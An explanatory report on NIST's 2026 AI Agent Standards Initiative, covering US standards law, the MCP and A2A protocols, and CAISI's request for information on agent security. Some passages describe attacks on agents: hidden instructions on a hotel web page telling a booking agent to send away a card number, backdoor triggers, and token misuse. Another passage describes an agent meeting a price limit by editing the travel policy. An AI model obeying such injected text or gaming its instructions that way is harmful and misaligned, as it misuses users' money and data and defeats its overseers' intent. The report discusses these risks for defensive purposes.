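# Open protocols and industry-led standards in NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

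## Agents, standards and the role of NIST

The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST launched it on 17 February 2026 to support industry-developed technical standards and open protocols, so that AI agents can act securely for their users and work with one another's systems. NIST cannot make companies adopt these standards, so it relies on research, published guidance, participation in the organisations that write standards, and a 1995 law that directs federal agencies to turn to those organisations before writing rules of their own.

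### AI agents and shared rules

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for a user, such as calling tools or making purchases. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot only suggests flights for a person to book. NIST's launch announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, described agents that could work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop.

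Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a business trip. The agent has to read the employee's calendar, look up the company's travel policy, search for flights and pay with a corporate card. The hotel may run its own reservations agent, in which case the employee's agent passes part of the job to a system that another company built, perhaps on another model. At each step, the two sides need a common way to list what each can do, to write a date or a price, and to report that a booking has failed. They also need a way to verify that the agent acts for this employee and how much it may spend.

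Engineers can settle all of this separately for each pair of systems, but the work multiplies. If ten companies sell agents and two hundred airlines, hotels and software vendors want to serve them, connecting every pair takes 2,000 custom connections. With shared rules, each of the 210 companies writes its own side once. The saving is smaller in practice because real markets never connect every pair. NIST argued that without reliable agents and interoperability, meaning the ability of separately built systems to work together, innovators could face a fragmented market and stunted adoption. It gave no figure for the loss it forecast. Sharing also carries a risk, since a flaw in a common protocol can appear in every product that implements it.

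### Protocols, specifications and standards

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two systems exchange. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, a browser sends a request in a fixed format, and the server returns the page or a numbered error, such as 404 for a page it cannot find. Because browsers and servers all follow the same rules, any browser works with any web server.

A specification is the document that sets out a protocol's rules. Protocols differ a good deal in who wrote the specification, who may change it, and what a company can do if it objects to a change.

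An open-source specification has a licence that lets anyone read, implement and copy it. Outsiders can usually propose changes, and a group of maintainers decides which to accept. CommonMark, a precise description of the Markdown formatting that programmers use on sites such as GitHub, works this way. Someone who dislikes a decision has no right of appeal, but can copy the text and start a rival version.

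A consortium is a membership group, usually of companies, that develops or maintains specifications outside the formal standards bodies. The USB Implementers Forum, whose members include Apple, Intel and Microsoft, publishes the specifications for the USB cables and ports on most computers.

A formal standard comes from a standards body, an organisation that adopts standards through a formal, open procedure. Examples are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's formal standard for shipping container dimensions, for instance, allows a crane in Rotterdam to lift a container packed in Shanghai.

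A specification can move from one of these arrangements to another. HTTP started as the work of a few people at the physics laboratory CERN, and the IETF later standardised it. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a formal body, has adopted USB specifications as international standards. The word "open" covers two different rights. An open procedure gives a company a say in what a specification will contain. An open licence gives it the right to use the specification, which it can easily have without a say in the contents.

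### NIST's legal position

NIST is a non-regulatory agency, according to its *Extended Fact Sheet* (2022). It does not license products or fine companies that ignore its advice. According to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*, NIST coordinates federal work on standards but does not control or oversee other agencies' standards work.

NIST's publications nonetheless gain force when someone with authority refers to them. One example is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks. NIST wrote it with industry, at first for the private owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids. In 2017 a presidential order directed federal agencies to use it. According to NIST, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, both organise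 their cybersecurity reviews around it. Statute also makes some NIST publications binding on federal agencies. IEEE's *Nist Standards* attributes their wide use in regulated industries and private firms to NIST's technical authority and the practical value of conforming.

Government purchasing can also make voluntary standards mandatory for suppliers, though this route is less stable. In September 2022, OMB told agencies to obtain a statement from software producers, before using their software, that they complied with NIST SP 800-218, a voluntary guide to secure software development. OMB later withdrew the memo that imposed this requirement and let agencies choose their own approach, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. Contracts can also make NIST guidance mandatory on a smaller scale. The Defense Department, for example,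 requires suppliers that hold sensitive government information to meet another NIST publication, SP 800-171.

Regulators also use NIST's work. The Department of Health and Human Services refers to NIST publications in its guidance on when patient records are encrypted well enough that a hospital does not have to report their loss as a breach.

In the business trip example, a NIST guideline on how an agent proves whom it represents would therefore not bind the airline or the hotel. A federal department could still write the guideline into its contract for a travel-booking system. A vendor that sells to both government and private customers would then have a reason to build the feature once and ship it to everyone.

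### The American standards system

In the United States, professional societies, trade associations and other private organisations write most standards, whereas in many countries a national standards body with close ties to government leads standards development. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also a private body, coordinates the US organisations. It accredits their procedures and approves their documents as American National Standards, but does not develop standards itself. By its own account, ANSI is also the sole US representative to ISO. More than 70 federal and state agencies or departments belong to ANSI, according to its *Federal Engagement in Standards-Related Activities*, and their staff sit on standards committees, often in leading positions.

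ANSI and NIST coordinate under a memorandum of understanding, which they last extended until 4 May 2026 (ANSI, 2024). On 6 January 2026, six weeks before the Initiative began, ANSI published a new edition of the United States Standards Strategy, in which it reaffirmed the commitment to standards led by the private sector (NIST, *United States Standards Strategy Released*, 2026). The Initiative's preference for industry-led work therefore applied a long-standing policy to a new technology.

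The legal basis is section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*. It requires federal agencies to use technical standards "developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult these bodies, and take part in their work when doing so serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency may make an exception if compliance would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must send OMB an explanation.

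OMB tells agencies how to apply the Act in Circular A-119. The current text is OMB (2016), which OMB's *Circulars* list still showed as the latest version in May 2026. Its operative rule is that agencies must use voluntary consensus standards in place of "government-unique" ones, meaning standards that the government develops for its own use, unless this is unlawful or impractical. The definition of a standard takes in "formats for information and communication exchange", so a protocol for agents falls within it. To count as a voluntary consensus standards body, an organisation needs a process with five attributes:

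- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts and prepare objections, gives participants access to one another's views, and resolves conflicts impartially.
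- Appeals: participants can bring procedural complaints to an impartial process.
- Consensus: the body seeks general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, and considers objections fairly.

If a standard contains patented technology, the body's policy must also make that technology available to implementers on non-discriminatory terms, either royalty-free or at a reasonable rate.

ANSI holds that every developer it accredits meets this definition. International organisations can meet it too, because the circular's test concerns the process and OMB applies it regardless of where a body is based. Company-run groups find it harder to qualify. A consortium that gives votes only to paying members, or permanent seats to its founders, may fall short on openness or balance even if its specification is excellent.

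How much that disadvantages the consortium depends on the exceptions, which are broad. Under OMB's definition, a consensus standard is "impractical" even if it is merely less useful than another standard. In that case, agencies should consider other specifications that meet their needs, bring good technical and economic results ("such as improved interoperability") and are widely used in the market. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use a suitable standard from elsewhere, ask a standards organisation to develop one, or write its own. OMB kept this flexibility partly because many commenters on the draft wanted room for emerging technologies, whose standards may not follow the traditional process exactly.

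A federal department that wants its AI travel agent to work with outside booking systems can thus choose a protocol from a consortium or a single company if no consensus standard does the job. Once a good consensus standard exists, the preference for consensus standards applies. OMB also treats the five attributes as matters of degree when an agency compares standards, alongside market use, the cost to small firms, and membership fees or other barriers to taking part. Moving a protocol from one company's control to a more open process therefore improves its standing with federal buyers, even when the technical text stays the same.

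Trade law also makes the international bodies important. A World Trade Organization agreement that OMB quotes in the circular requires member countries to base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Those who shape an ISO standard for agents may therefore also shape regulation in many countries.

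### CAISI, the Information Technology Laboratory and the NCCoE

The centre that leads the Initiative began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in 2023 and placed inside NIST. The institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the centre has since changed its name again, to CAISSI.

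The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors in adversaries' systems, and represent US interests against what Lutnick called burdensome foreign regulation. On standards, it was to help industry develop voluntary ones and work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to secure US dominance of international ones.

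Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carson's view fits the testing work better, because agreements with developers and evaluations of dangerous capabilities remained on the task list. Carvao's point holds for the purpose of the work, since competing with other countries and opposing their regulation were now among the centre's formal duties.

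The centre also continued its earlier research on agent security. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) describes how the centre built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether an attacker could hijack an agent working there. The attacker does this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. In the business trip example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden line telling the agent to send the traveller's card number elsewhere. The centre published its first experiments of this kind in January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, and later built a system that automatically searches for successful attacks.

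The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of NIST's six research laboratories, is older and much broader, with fields ranging from mathematics and statistics to cybersecurity. It does most of NIST's routine work on computing standards. ITL staff take part in outside standards organisations, and ANSI has accredited the laboratory itself as a standards developer since October 1984, according to NIST's *About ITL*. In a pilot project called "Zero Drafts", NIST writes an early draft on a topic such as the documentation of AI models, collects public comments, and plans to submit the result to a standards organisation, which then makes the formal decision.

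The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is part of ITL's Applied Cybersecurity Division, according to NCCoE's *About the Center*. NIST founded it in 2012 with the State of Maryland and Montgomery County. Its staff build working examples of security solutions from commercial products that implement existing standards. NIST's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE)* explains that they then publish the steps in the SP 1800 series of guides, in enough detail for another organisation to repeat them. Companies join a project by signing a cooperative research agreement, under which they supply hardware, software or expertise (NCCoE, 2026).

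CAISI leads the Initiative, and ITL works alongside it. CAISI took up the security of agent systems, while ITL, through the NCCoE, took up identity and authorization, which cover how a system establishes which agent it is dealing with and decides what that agent may do. An NCCoE demonstration could recreate the business trip in a laboratory, with one vendor's agent, another's identity service and a third's booking tool, to show whether products that each follow a standard on paper work together.

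## How companies built MCP and A2A (2024 to 2025)

### From M × N connections to M + N

In general, M AI applications that each use N tools need up to M × N separate connections, but only about M + N implementations of a common protocol. This is why the earlier example needed 210 implementations instead of 2,000 connections.

A shared protocol saves more work as more applications and tools adopt it. If 5 applications use 40 tools, adding a sixth application takes 40 more connections without the protocol but only one more implementation with it. The protocol saves no work for two applications and two tools, which need four pieces of work either way, or for one application and 40 tools, which need 40 connections without it and 41 implementations with it. A protocol that only one company's application supports therefore saves the tool makers nothing, so its inventor has a good reason to want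 competitors to adopt it.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that hand work to one another. Connecting each pair of 20 agents separately would take 190 integrations, but with a common protocol they need only 20 implementations.

Two protocols came to dominate this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to external tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. The company's announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), said that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale. Google launched A2A in April 2025.

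### The parts of MCP

MCP borrows from the Language Server Protocol, an earlier success in programming tools, as Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) acknowledges. Any code editor that implements the Language Server Protocol can support any programming language whose tools also implement it. The account below follows the MCP version dated 25 November 2025, which was in force when NIST launched the Initiative.

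An MCP connection has a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application the user works with. A server is a program that offers data or functions, such as a calendar or a flight search. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, and the host creates a separate client for each server. In the business trip example, a travel assistant that uses the employee's calendar, the company's document store and a flight search would run three clients. The host coordinates them, applies the security policy and handles the user's decisions about what to authorize.

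Despite its name, the server may run on the employee's own laptop. According to MCP's architecture overview, a local server exchanges messages with the host through the operating system's standard input and output, and a remote one uses HTTP. Both use the same message format, JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for sending a named request and its parameters as structured text.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Model Context Protocol's *Server concepts* distinguishes them by who decides when to use them, and happens to illustrate them with a trip as well:

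| Feature | What it is | Who decides to use it | In the business trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that looks something up or takes an action | The AI model | Search for flights, add the trip to the calendar |
| Resource | Data that the application can read | The application | The travel policy, the employee's free dates |
| Prompt | A template for a common request | The user | A "plan a trip" form with destination, dates and budget |

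Servers can also send requests. A server can use a feature called elicitation to ask the user for missing information, such as a seat preference. It can use another, called sampling, to request text from the host's AI model, so the developer of a small flight server does not have to pay for a model or tie the server to a particular one.

### A flight search over MCP

A connection opens with a handshake, which Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) sets out. The client sends a request named `initialize` with the protocol version it wants to use, the optional features it supports, and its own name. If the server supports that version, it must reply with the same one. Otherwise it proposes another, and a client that cannot work with the proposal should disconnect. The server's reply also lists the server's features. The client then confirms that it is ready, and normal work begins. (The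 revision of 28 July 2026 abolished this handshake and put the same information into every request, as Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains.)

Both sides may then use only the features they have agreed on. If the travel assistant did not declare elicitation, the flight server cannot use MCP to ask the employee about seats. Two products can therefore both conform to MCP and still have only a few of its features in common.

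Next, the client requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs with their types. A flight search might require an origin, a destination and a date. The host passes these descriptions to the AI model. When the model decides that it needs flights from Boston to Chicago, it selects the tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends this message:

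```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "searchFlights",
    "arguments": {
      "origin": "Boston",
      "destination": "Chicago",
      "date": "2026-03-09"
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and returns the result under the same `id`, so that the client can match the answer to the request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
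  "result": {
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "08:10, nonstop, $212. 11:45, nonstop, $187."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the material in front of the model, which can then compare the fares with the travel policy.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the model enters a date in the past, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and an explanation, for instance that the departure date must be in the future, so the model can correct the date and try again. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code, which the model is less likely to be able to fix.

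MCP fixes the form of these messages and leaves their content to each developer. One airline may call its tool `searchFlights` and ask for an "origin", while another calls it `find_fares` and asks for a "departure airport". In conventional software, a programmer would write code for each variant. With MCP, the AI model uses each tool's description to work out what to enter. The reduction from M × N to M + N therefore depends partly on how well the model interprets these descriptions. A vague or false description can prevent that reduction even when every message is well formed.

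### Consent and authorization in MCP

Searching for flights is harmless, but booking one spends the company's money. MCP handles permission between the host and the user, and between the client and the server.

The Model Context Protocol specification states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. This requirement is weaker than it looks because the specification follows an internet standards convention that gives "MUST" and "SHOULD" their technical force only in capital letters, and the "must" here is in lower case. The more detailed rules on tools do use capitals, but they say that a human SHOULD be able to deny a call, and "SHOULD" allows exceptions. A host that books a hotel without asking therefore arguably still conforms. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. A server receives the same `tools/call` message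 whether the employee clicked "approve" or never saw the request.

For the connection to a remote server, MCP relies on OAuth, a widely used standard that gives an application limited access to an account without the user's password. Suppose the flight server keeps the employee's bookings. The rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) lead to the following sequence:

1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and indicates which authorization server, the service that issues permissions, the client should use.
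2. The employee signs in there and approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for this permission. The client attaches it to every later request.
4. If a request needs a permission that the token does not cover, the server names the missing permission, and the client can go back for a broader token.

Each token is for one MCP server. The client must name that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. Without these restrictions, a malicious hotel server could try to use the token it received to access the employee's calendar.

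Authorization is optional in MCP, however, and a local server should instead take its credentials from its environment on the computer, such as a key in a settings file. The November 2025 version added a recommended way for a client to identify itself, by giving a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This makes it easier for a travel assistant, for example, to connect to a hotel's server when the two companies have never dealt with each other.

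### A2A and the agent card

With an MCP tool, the host knows the inputs in advance and usually expects a quick answer. Google designed A2A for working with another company's agent, which may need hours, ask questions along the way or decline the job, and whose owner may not want to reveal how it works. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Official Specification* (version 0.3.0) treats the other agent as opaque, meaning the two agents cooperate without access to each other's memory, plans or tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts both protocols, presents this as the whole difference between A2A and MCP.

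In A2A, the agent that requests work is the client, and the agent that performs it is the server, or remote agent. Each remote agent has to provide an agent card, a structured text file with the agent's name and provider, the address for requests, the formats it accepts, the ways a client can prove its identity, and a list of skills. A flight agent's card might list "find flights" and "change a booking", each with a description and sample requests.

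A client can find the card in several ways. If it has the company's web domain, it can look for a file named `agent-card.json` in a standard location there. It can also search a catalogue of agents, which may be public or belong to one company, or a developer can enter the card's address in the client's settings. A2A does not supply the catalogue, so the employee's agent cannot use the protocol alone to find every company that sells flights to Chicago. The remote agent may also keep a fuller card for clients that have signed in, which could list, for example, skills that only corporate customers can use.

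Version 0.3.0 of A2A permits three ways to carry messages: JSON-RPC, gRPC (which uses a binary format), and plain HTTP requests with JSON. The three have equal status, and an agent must support at least one. A client that implements only gRPC therefore cannot communicate with an agent that offers only JSON-RPC, although both comply with the specification. Developers can avoid this by supporting more than one method, but doing so adds back some of the work that a common protocol should save them.

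### Handing over the flight search

Suppose the employee's agent, which the employer runs, leaves the flight search to an agent at an online travel agency. It reads the agency's card, obtains the credentials that the card calls for, and sends a message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-1",
  "method": "message/send",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "role": "user",
      "parts": [
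        {
          "kind": "text",
          "text": "Find a flight from Boston to Chicago on 9 March."
        }
      ],
      "messageId": "msg-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The request is an ordinary sentence, without the fixed fields of the MCP call. A message can also contain files or structured data, and the receiving agent has to interpret the contents.

The agency's agent may answer a simple question at once. For anything longer it creates a task, the unit of work in A2A, and gives it an identifier. The task then has a state that the employee's agent can follow:

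- *Submitted* and *working* mean that the agency's agent has received the job or has begun it.
- *Input-required* means that it has paused for more information, and *auth-required* that it needs further credentials.
- *Completed*, *failed*, *canceled* and *rejected* are final.

There is also an *unknown* state for cases where the agent cannot determine the status.

Here, the agency's agent sets the task to *input-required* and asks for a return date. The employee's agent knows the date from the calendar, or else asks the employee, and replies with the same task identifier. The search resumes. If it takes long, the employee's agent can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address to which the agency sends a notification. When the agency's agent has finished, it returns the completed task with its output, which A2A calls an artifact:

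```json
{
  "id": "task-81",
  "contextId": "chicago-trip",
  "status": { "state": "completed" },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "result-1",
      "name": "FlightOptions.json",
      "parts": [
        {
          "kind": "data",
          "data": {
            "from": "BOS",
            "to": "ORD",
            "departure": "2026-03-09T08:10",
            "return": "2026-03-11T17:30",
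            "priceUSD": 398
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  ],
  "kind": "task"
}
```

A finished task cannot restart. If the employee's meeting moves to Tuesday, the employee's agent has to open a new task, and the shared `contextId` can link it to the old one. The field names inside the flight data are the agency's own choice, since A2A has no standard vocabulary for flights, and another agency might write `fare` where this one has `priceUSD`. (Version 1.0 of A2A later renamed many of the protocol's own methods, states and fields, according to Agentic AI Foundation.)

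The agency's agent may well use MCP internally to query the airlines, but the employee's agent cannot see this. The two protocols can work together in this way, although they overlap more than their descriptions suggest. A developer could present the whole flight agent as a single MCP tool with a text box for the request. By November 2025, MCP also had elicitation for asking the user questions and an experimental feature, also called tasks, for jobs whose results arrive later. A2A is still better suited to dealings between two independent companies, because its cards, states and refusals are designed for an independent party on the other side.

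### Adoption and rival protocols

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) reported on the day of MCP's release that several technology firms had already adopted it. The turning point was in March 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, announced support for MCP. From then on, tool makers could reach both companies' users with one MCP server, and they began to benefit from the M + N arithmetic. Anthropic had published MCP under an open-source licence, so OpenAI needed no permission and paid no fee.

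Outsiders also worked on the text. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes students, hobbyists, start-up engineers and corporate architects who submitted formal proposals for changes and wrote software development kits in additional programming languages. This is the project's own account, and it does not show how much these contributors influenced the final decisions.

Google gave up sole ownership of A2A within about three months of launching it. On 23 June 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would run A2A. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) names the founding companies as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Several of them compete with Google in cloud computing and probably did not want to build on a protocol that Google could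 change at will. Google kept a commercial interest in A2A. In July it announced tools that let developers build A2A agents on its cloud service and sell them (Surapaneni and Stephens, 2025, *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*).

The number of organisations supporting A2A rose from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. This is a weak measure of use, because a company can publicly support a protocol without using it.

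A2A competed directly with the Agent Communication Protocol, which IBM had released in March 2025, also for communication between agents. Developers who wanted their agents to reach agents on either protocol would have had to implement both. IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Other projects addressed problems that A2A leaves to its users. Cisco started AGNTCY, which included directories and identity for agents and was intended to work with A2A and MCP. The Agent Network Protocol, an independent open-source project, gave each agent an identifier whose ownership it could prove without a central registry. Neither AGNTCY nor the Agent Network Protocol had displaced A2A when the Initiative began.

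MCP moved to the newly founded Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A followed in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. In February 2026, between the two moves, NIST faced two specifications that had open licences and support from most of the large American AI and cloud companies, but no approval from any formal standards body.

### Trust and authority

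Neither protocol shows whether the other party is trustworthy. When the employee's agent connects to the travel agency over the web, it can check a certificate showing that it has reached the domain in the address. This rules out some impostors, but it does not establish that the agency is honest, that its fares are real, or that its agent can do what its card describes.

The card is the provider's description of itself. A2A lets the provider sign it cryptographically so that a client can detect changes and check whose key produced the signature, but version 0.3.0 does not require signing. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Even a valid signature proves only who made the claims, so a fraudulent agency can still sign a card that contains false ones.

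MCP has the same gap. Clients must not trust a server's annotations about its tools, such as a label saying that a tool only reads data, unless the server itself is trusted. The specification does not define how to determine that, so the company that runs the host, or the employee, must decide. The gap matters more for agents than for ordinary software because the model acts on what it reads. A tool description or search result can contain hidden instructions like those CAISI used in its hijacking tests, and a valid MCP message will carry them.

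The second open problem is whether a request carries the user's authority. A2A messages do not contain identity information. The employee's agent obtains its credentials outside the protocol and sends them in the HTTP headers, the part of a web request that precedes the content. The travel agency's agent must check them, and then applies its own rules about what this client may do. If the credentials belong to the employer's booking system, the agency learns only that the employer's system sent the request, not whether an employee asked for the trip, whether a manager approved $398, or whether the booking agent had just read a malicious web page. The `"role": "user"` label in the message does not show this either, because A2A puts it on everything from the client's side, including text that no person wrote.

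An MCP access token comes closer, because a particular employee may have approved it. But the approval usually covers a category of action, such as making bookings, and the token is valid for every booking until it expires. A $400 limit or a restriction to one trip has to come from somewhere else.

Longer chains make this harder. Suppose the travel agency's agent needs the employee's frequent-flyer account at an airline. Under A2A, it should pause the task as *auth-required* and explain what it needs. The employee's agent then gets the extra credentials and supplies them, possibly in a message to the agency. The agency's agent would then hold credentials for the airline account, and A2A has no standard way to limit their use to this one task. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens prevents the simplest form of this problem, but a server that calls another service still needs to get authority for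 that call some other way.

In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a partial answer for purchases. It adds signed records of what the user agreed to buy. According to the Linux Foundation, more than 60 payments and finance organisations supported it by spring 2026. AP2 would help with paying for the flight, but the document store would still need another way to check whether the agent may open the travel policy, and the airline would need one to check whether the agent may change an existing seat.

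A2A's designers chose to treat agents as standard business applications and reuse companies' existing security methods, so that a bank or an airline would not have to replace its login system before trying an agent. As a result, two firms can both implement A2A correctly and still be unable to complete a booking, because one issues credentials that the other cannot obtain or does not accept.

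## NIST asks for comment and launches the Initiative (January and February 2026)

NIST took up the security of agents before their protocols. On 8 January 2026, nearly six weeks before the Initiative launched, CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. A Request for Information (RFI) is a voluntary call for evidence, made before the agency has a proposal. CAISI opened a public docket for comments (NIST-2025-0035), set a deadline of 9 March, and promised to post all relevant comments online without redaction.

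### What the RFI covered

CAISI defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the code that gives the model tools and lets it take discretionary actions. The system may also contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. In the business trip example, the agent system is the model, the travel assistant's program and its tools. Any of these can have a weakness. A model that usually resists hidden instructions can still do damage if the program gives it access to a corporate card with no spending limit.

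CAISI wanted comments only on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as booking a flight. It excluded chatbots that only look up and quote information, such as a travel policy. It also excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The remaining scope covered attacks on agents and harm that agents cause without an attacker's help.

Ordinary software flaws, such as a faulty login check, were outside the focus too. CAISI asked about the risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, and it described three:

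- An attacker manipulates the model through data, either in training or in use. The hidden line on the hotel's web page is an attack in use, known as indirect prompt injection.
- Someone deliberately builds a backdoor into the model, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.
- A model that nobody has tampered with harms security anyway. It may, for example, satisfy the letter of its instructions and defeat their purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. An agent with orders to keep a trip within the policy's price limit might edit the policy, if it has access to the file.

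The last item is notable because security guidance usually assumes an adversary. Screening web pages for hidden instructions would not stop an agent that rewrites the travel policy unprompted.

CAISI was already considering some remedies. Two are long-standing cybersecurity principles: least privilege, which gives each component only the access its task requires, and zero trust, which requires checking every request, even from inside the company's network. Another, instruction hierarchy, is specific to AI models. Developers train the model to prioritize instructions from its developer and user over any other text it processes during a task.

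### The questions

The RFI has 24 lettered questions in five groups, many with further questions under them.

| Group | What CAISI asked | A question of this kind about the business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Which threats are unique to agents, how they vary and change, whether they hold back adoption, and what is different when several agents work together | Can a hotel's web page take over the booking agent? |
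| Security practices | Which controls work on the model, on the system and through human oversight, how mature they are, and which existing cybersecurity guidelines apply | Should a manager approve each purchase? |
| Assessment | How to find weaknesses during development and detect incidents later, and what model developers should disclose to the companies that build on their models | What should the travel company know about the model's weak points? |
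| Deployment environment | How to restrict, monitor and reverse an agent's actions, and how to manage its dealings with people, websites, machines and other agents | Can the employer undo a wrong booking? |
| Additional considerations | Where research and government collaboration are most needed, and how other countries approach the problem | Which of these problems needs the government at all? |

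NIST marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. They cover the threats unique to agents and how these are changing, the available controls and guidelines, methods of assessment, and ways to restrict, reverse and monitor what agents do. The list leaves out the questions on multi-agent systems and on an agent's interactions with other agents, the two that come closest to the situation A2A was designed for. None of the 24 questions is about interoperability or any protocol.

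The RFI was thus better suited to gathering evidence on how to secure one company's agent than on how to connect agents from many companies. CAISI intended to use the answers for voluntary guidelines and best practices and for its own evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. (A summary of the replies followed in May, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.)

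### Why NIST expected slow adoption

When CAISI launched the Initiative on 17 February, it addressed interoperability as well as security. NIST reasoned that an agent's practical value depends on how well it works with outside systems and internal data, and that a lack of interoperability or of confidence in agents' reliability could limit that value.

Fragmentation and mistrust are different problems. If airlines support one protocol and hotels another, the market is fragmented. The developer of a travel-booking agent has to build for both or give up part of the market, and a cautious customer may wait to see which protocol survives. Mistrust can stop a booking even if everyone uses the same protocol. An employer may refuse to give the agent a card, or a hotel may block all agents because it cannot tell an honest one from a fraudulent one.

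The worry about mistrust looks better founded than the worry about fragmentation. Most of the large American AI and cloud companies already backed MCP and A2A without a government standard, so the market was not obviously going to fragment. But neither protocol established whether a user had authorized an agent to make a particular purchase.

NIST offered no evidence on either point at the launch. CAISI had asked in the RFI how far security risks were holding back the use of agents, so it was still collecting evidence for something assumed in the launch announcement. That question was not among the nine priorities.

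### Pillar one: industry-led standards

NIST divided the Initiative into three "pillars". The launch announcement gives their aims, and NIST's page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) explains how it intends to achieve them.

Under the first pillar, NIST aims to help industry develop standards for agents and to support US leadership in international standards bodies. Its methods are technical convenings, gap analyses and voluntary guidelines. The convenings would bring together specialists, such as engineers from AI companies, airlines and payment firms. In a gap analysis, NIST would compare what agents need with what existing standards provide. It might find, for example, that MCP has no standard way to limit an approval to one trip, and then look for an existing standard that could fill the gap.

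NIST would then use the results in guidelines meant "to inform industry-led standardization". Standards bodies could adopt, change or ignore the guidelines, which is consistent with the 1995 Act's preference for standards written by private organisations.

Internationally, NIST planned to work with other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), to involve more people and "maintain leadership", which implies that the United States already leads. Both launch pages also mention the aim of cementing US dominance in technology. Open protocols serve that aim only indirectly, because foreign companies can implement them as freely as American ones. Any US advantage would have to come from writing the protocols or being first to build on them.

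### Pillar two: community-led protocols

The second pillar is the closest to MCP and A2A. In the launch announcement, NIST said it would foster "community-led open source protocol development and maintenance for agents". Maintenance means the work after release, such as fixing errors and reviewing proposed changes, and it is easy to neglect once a protocol is widely used.

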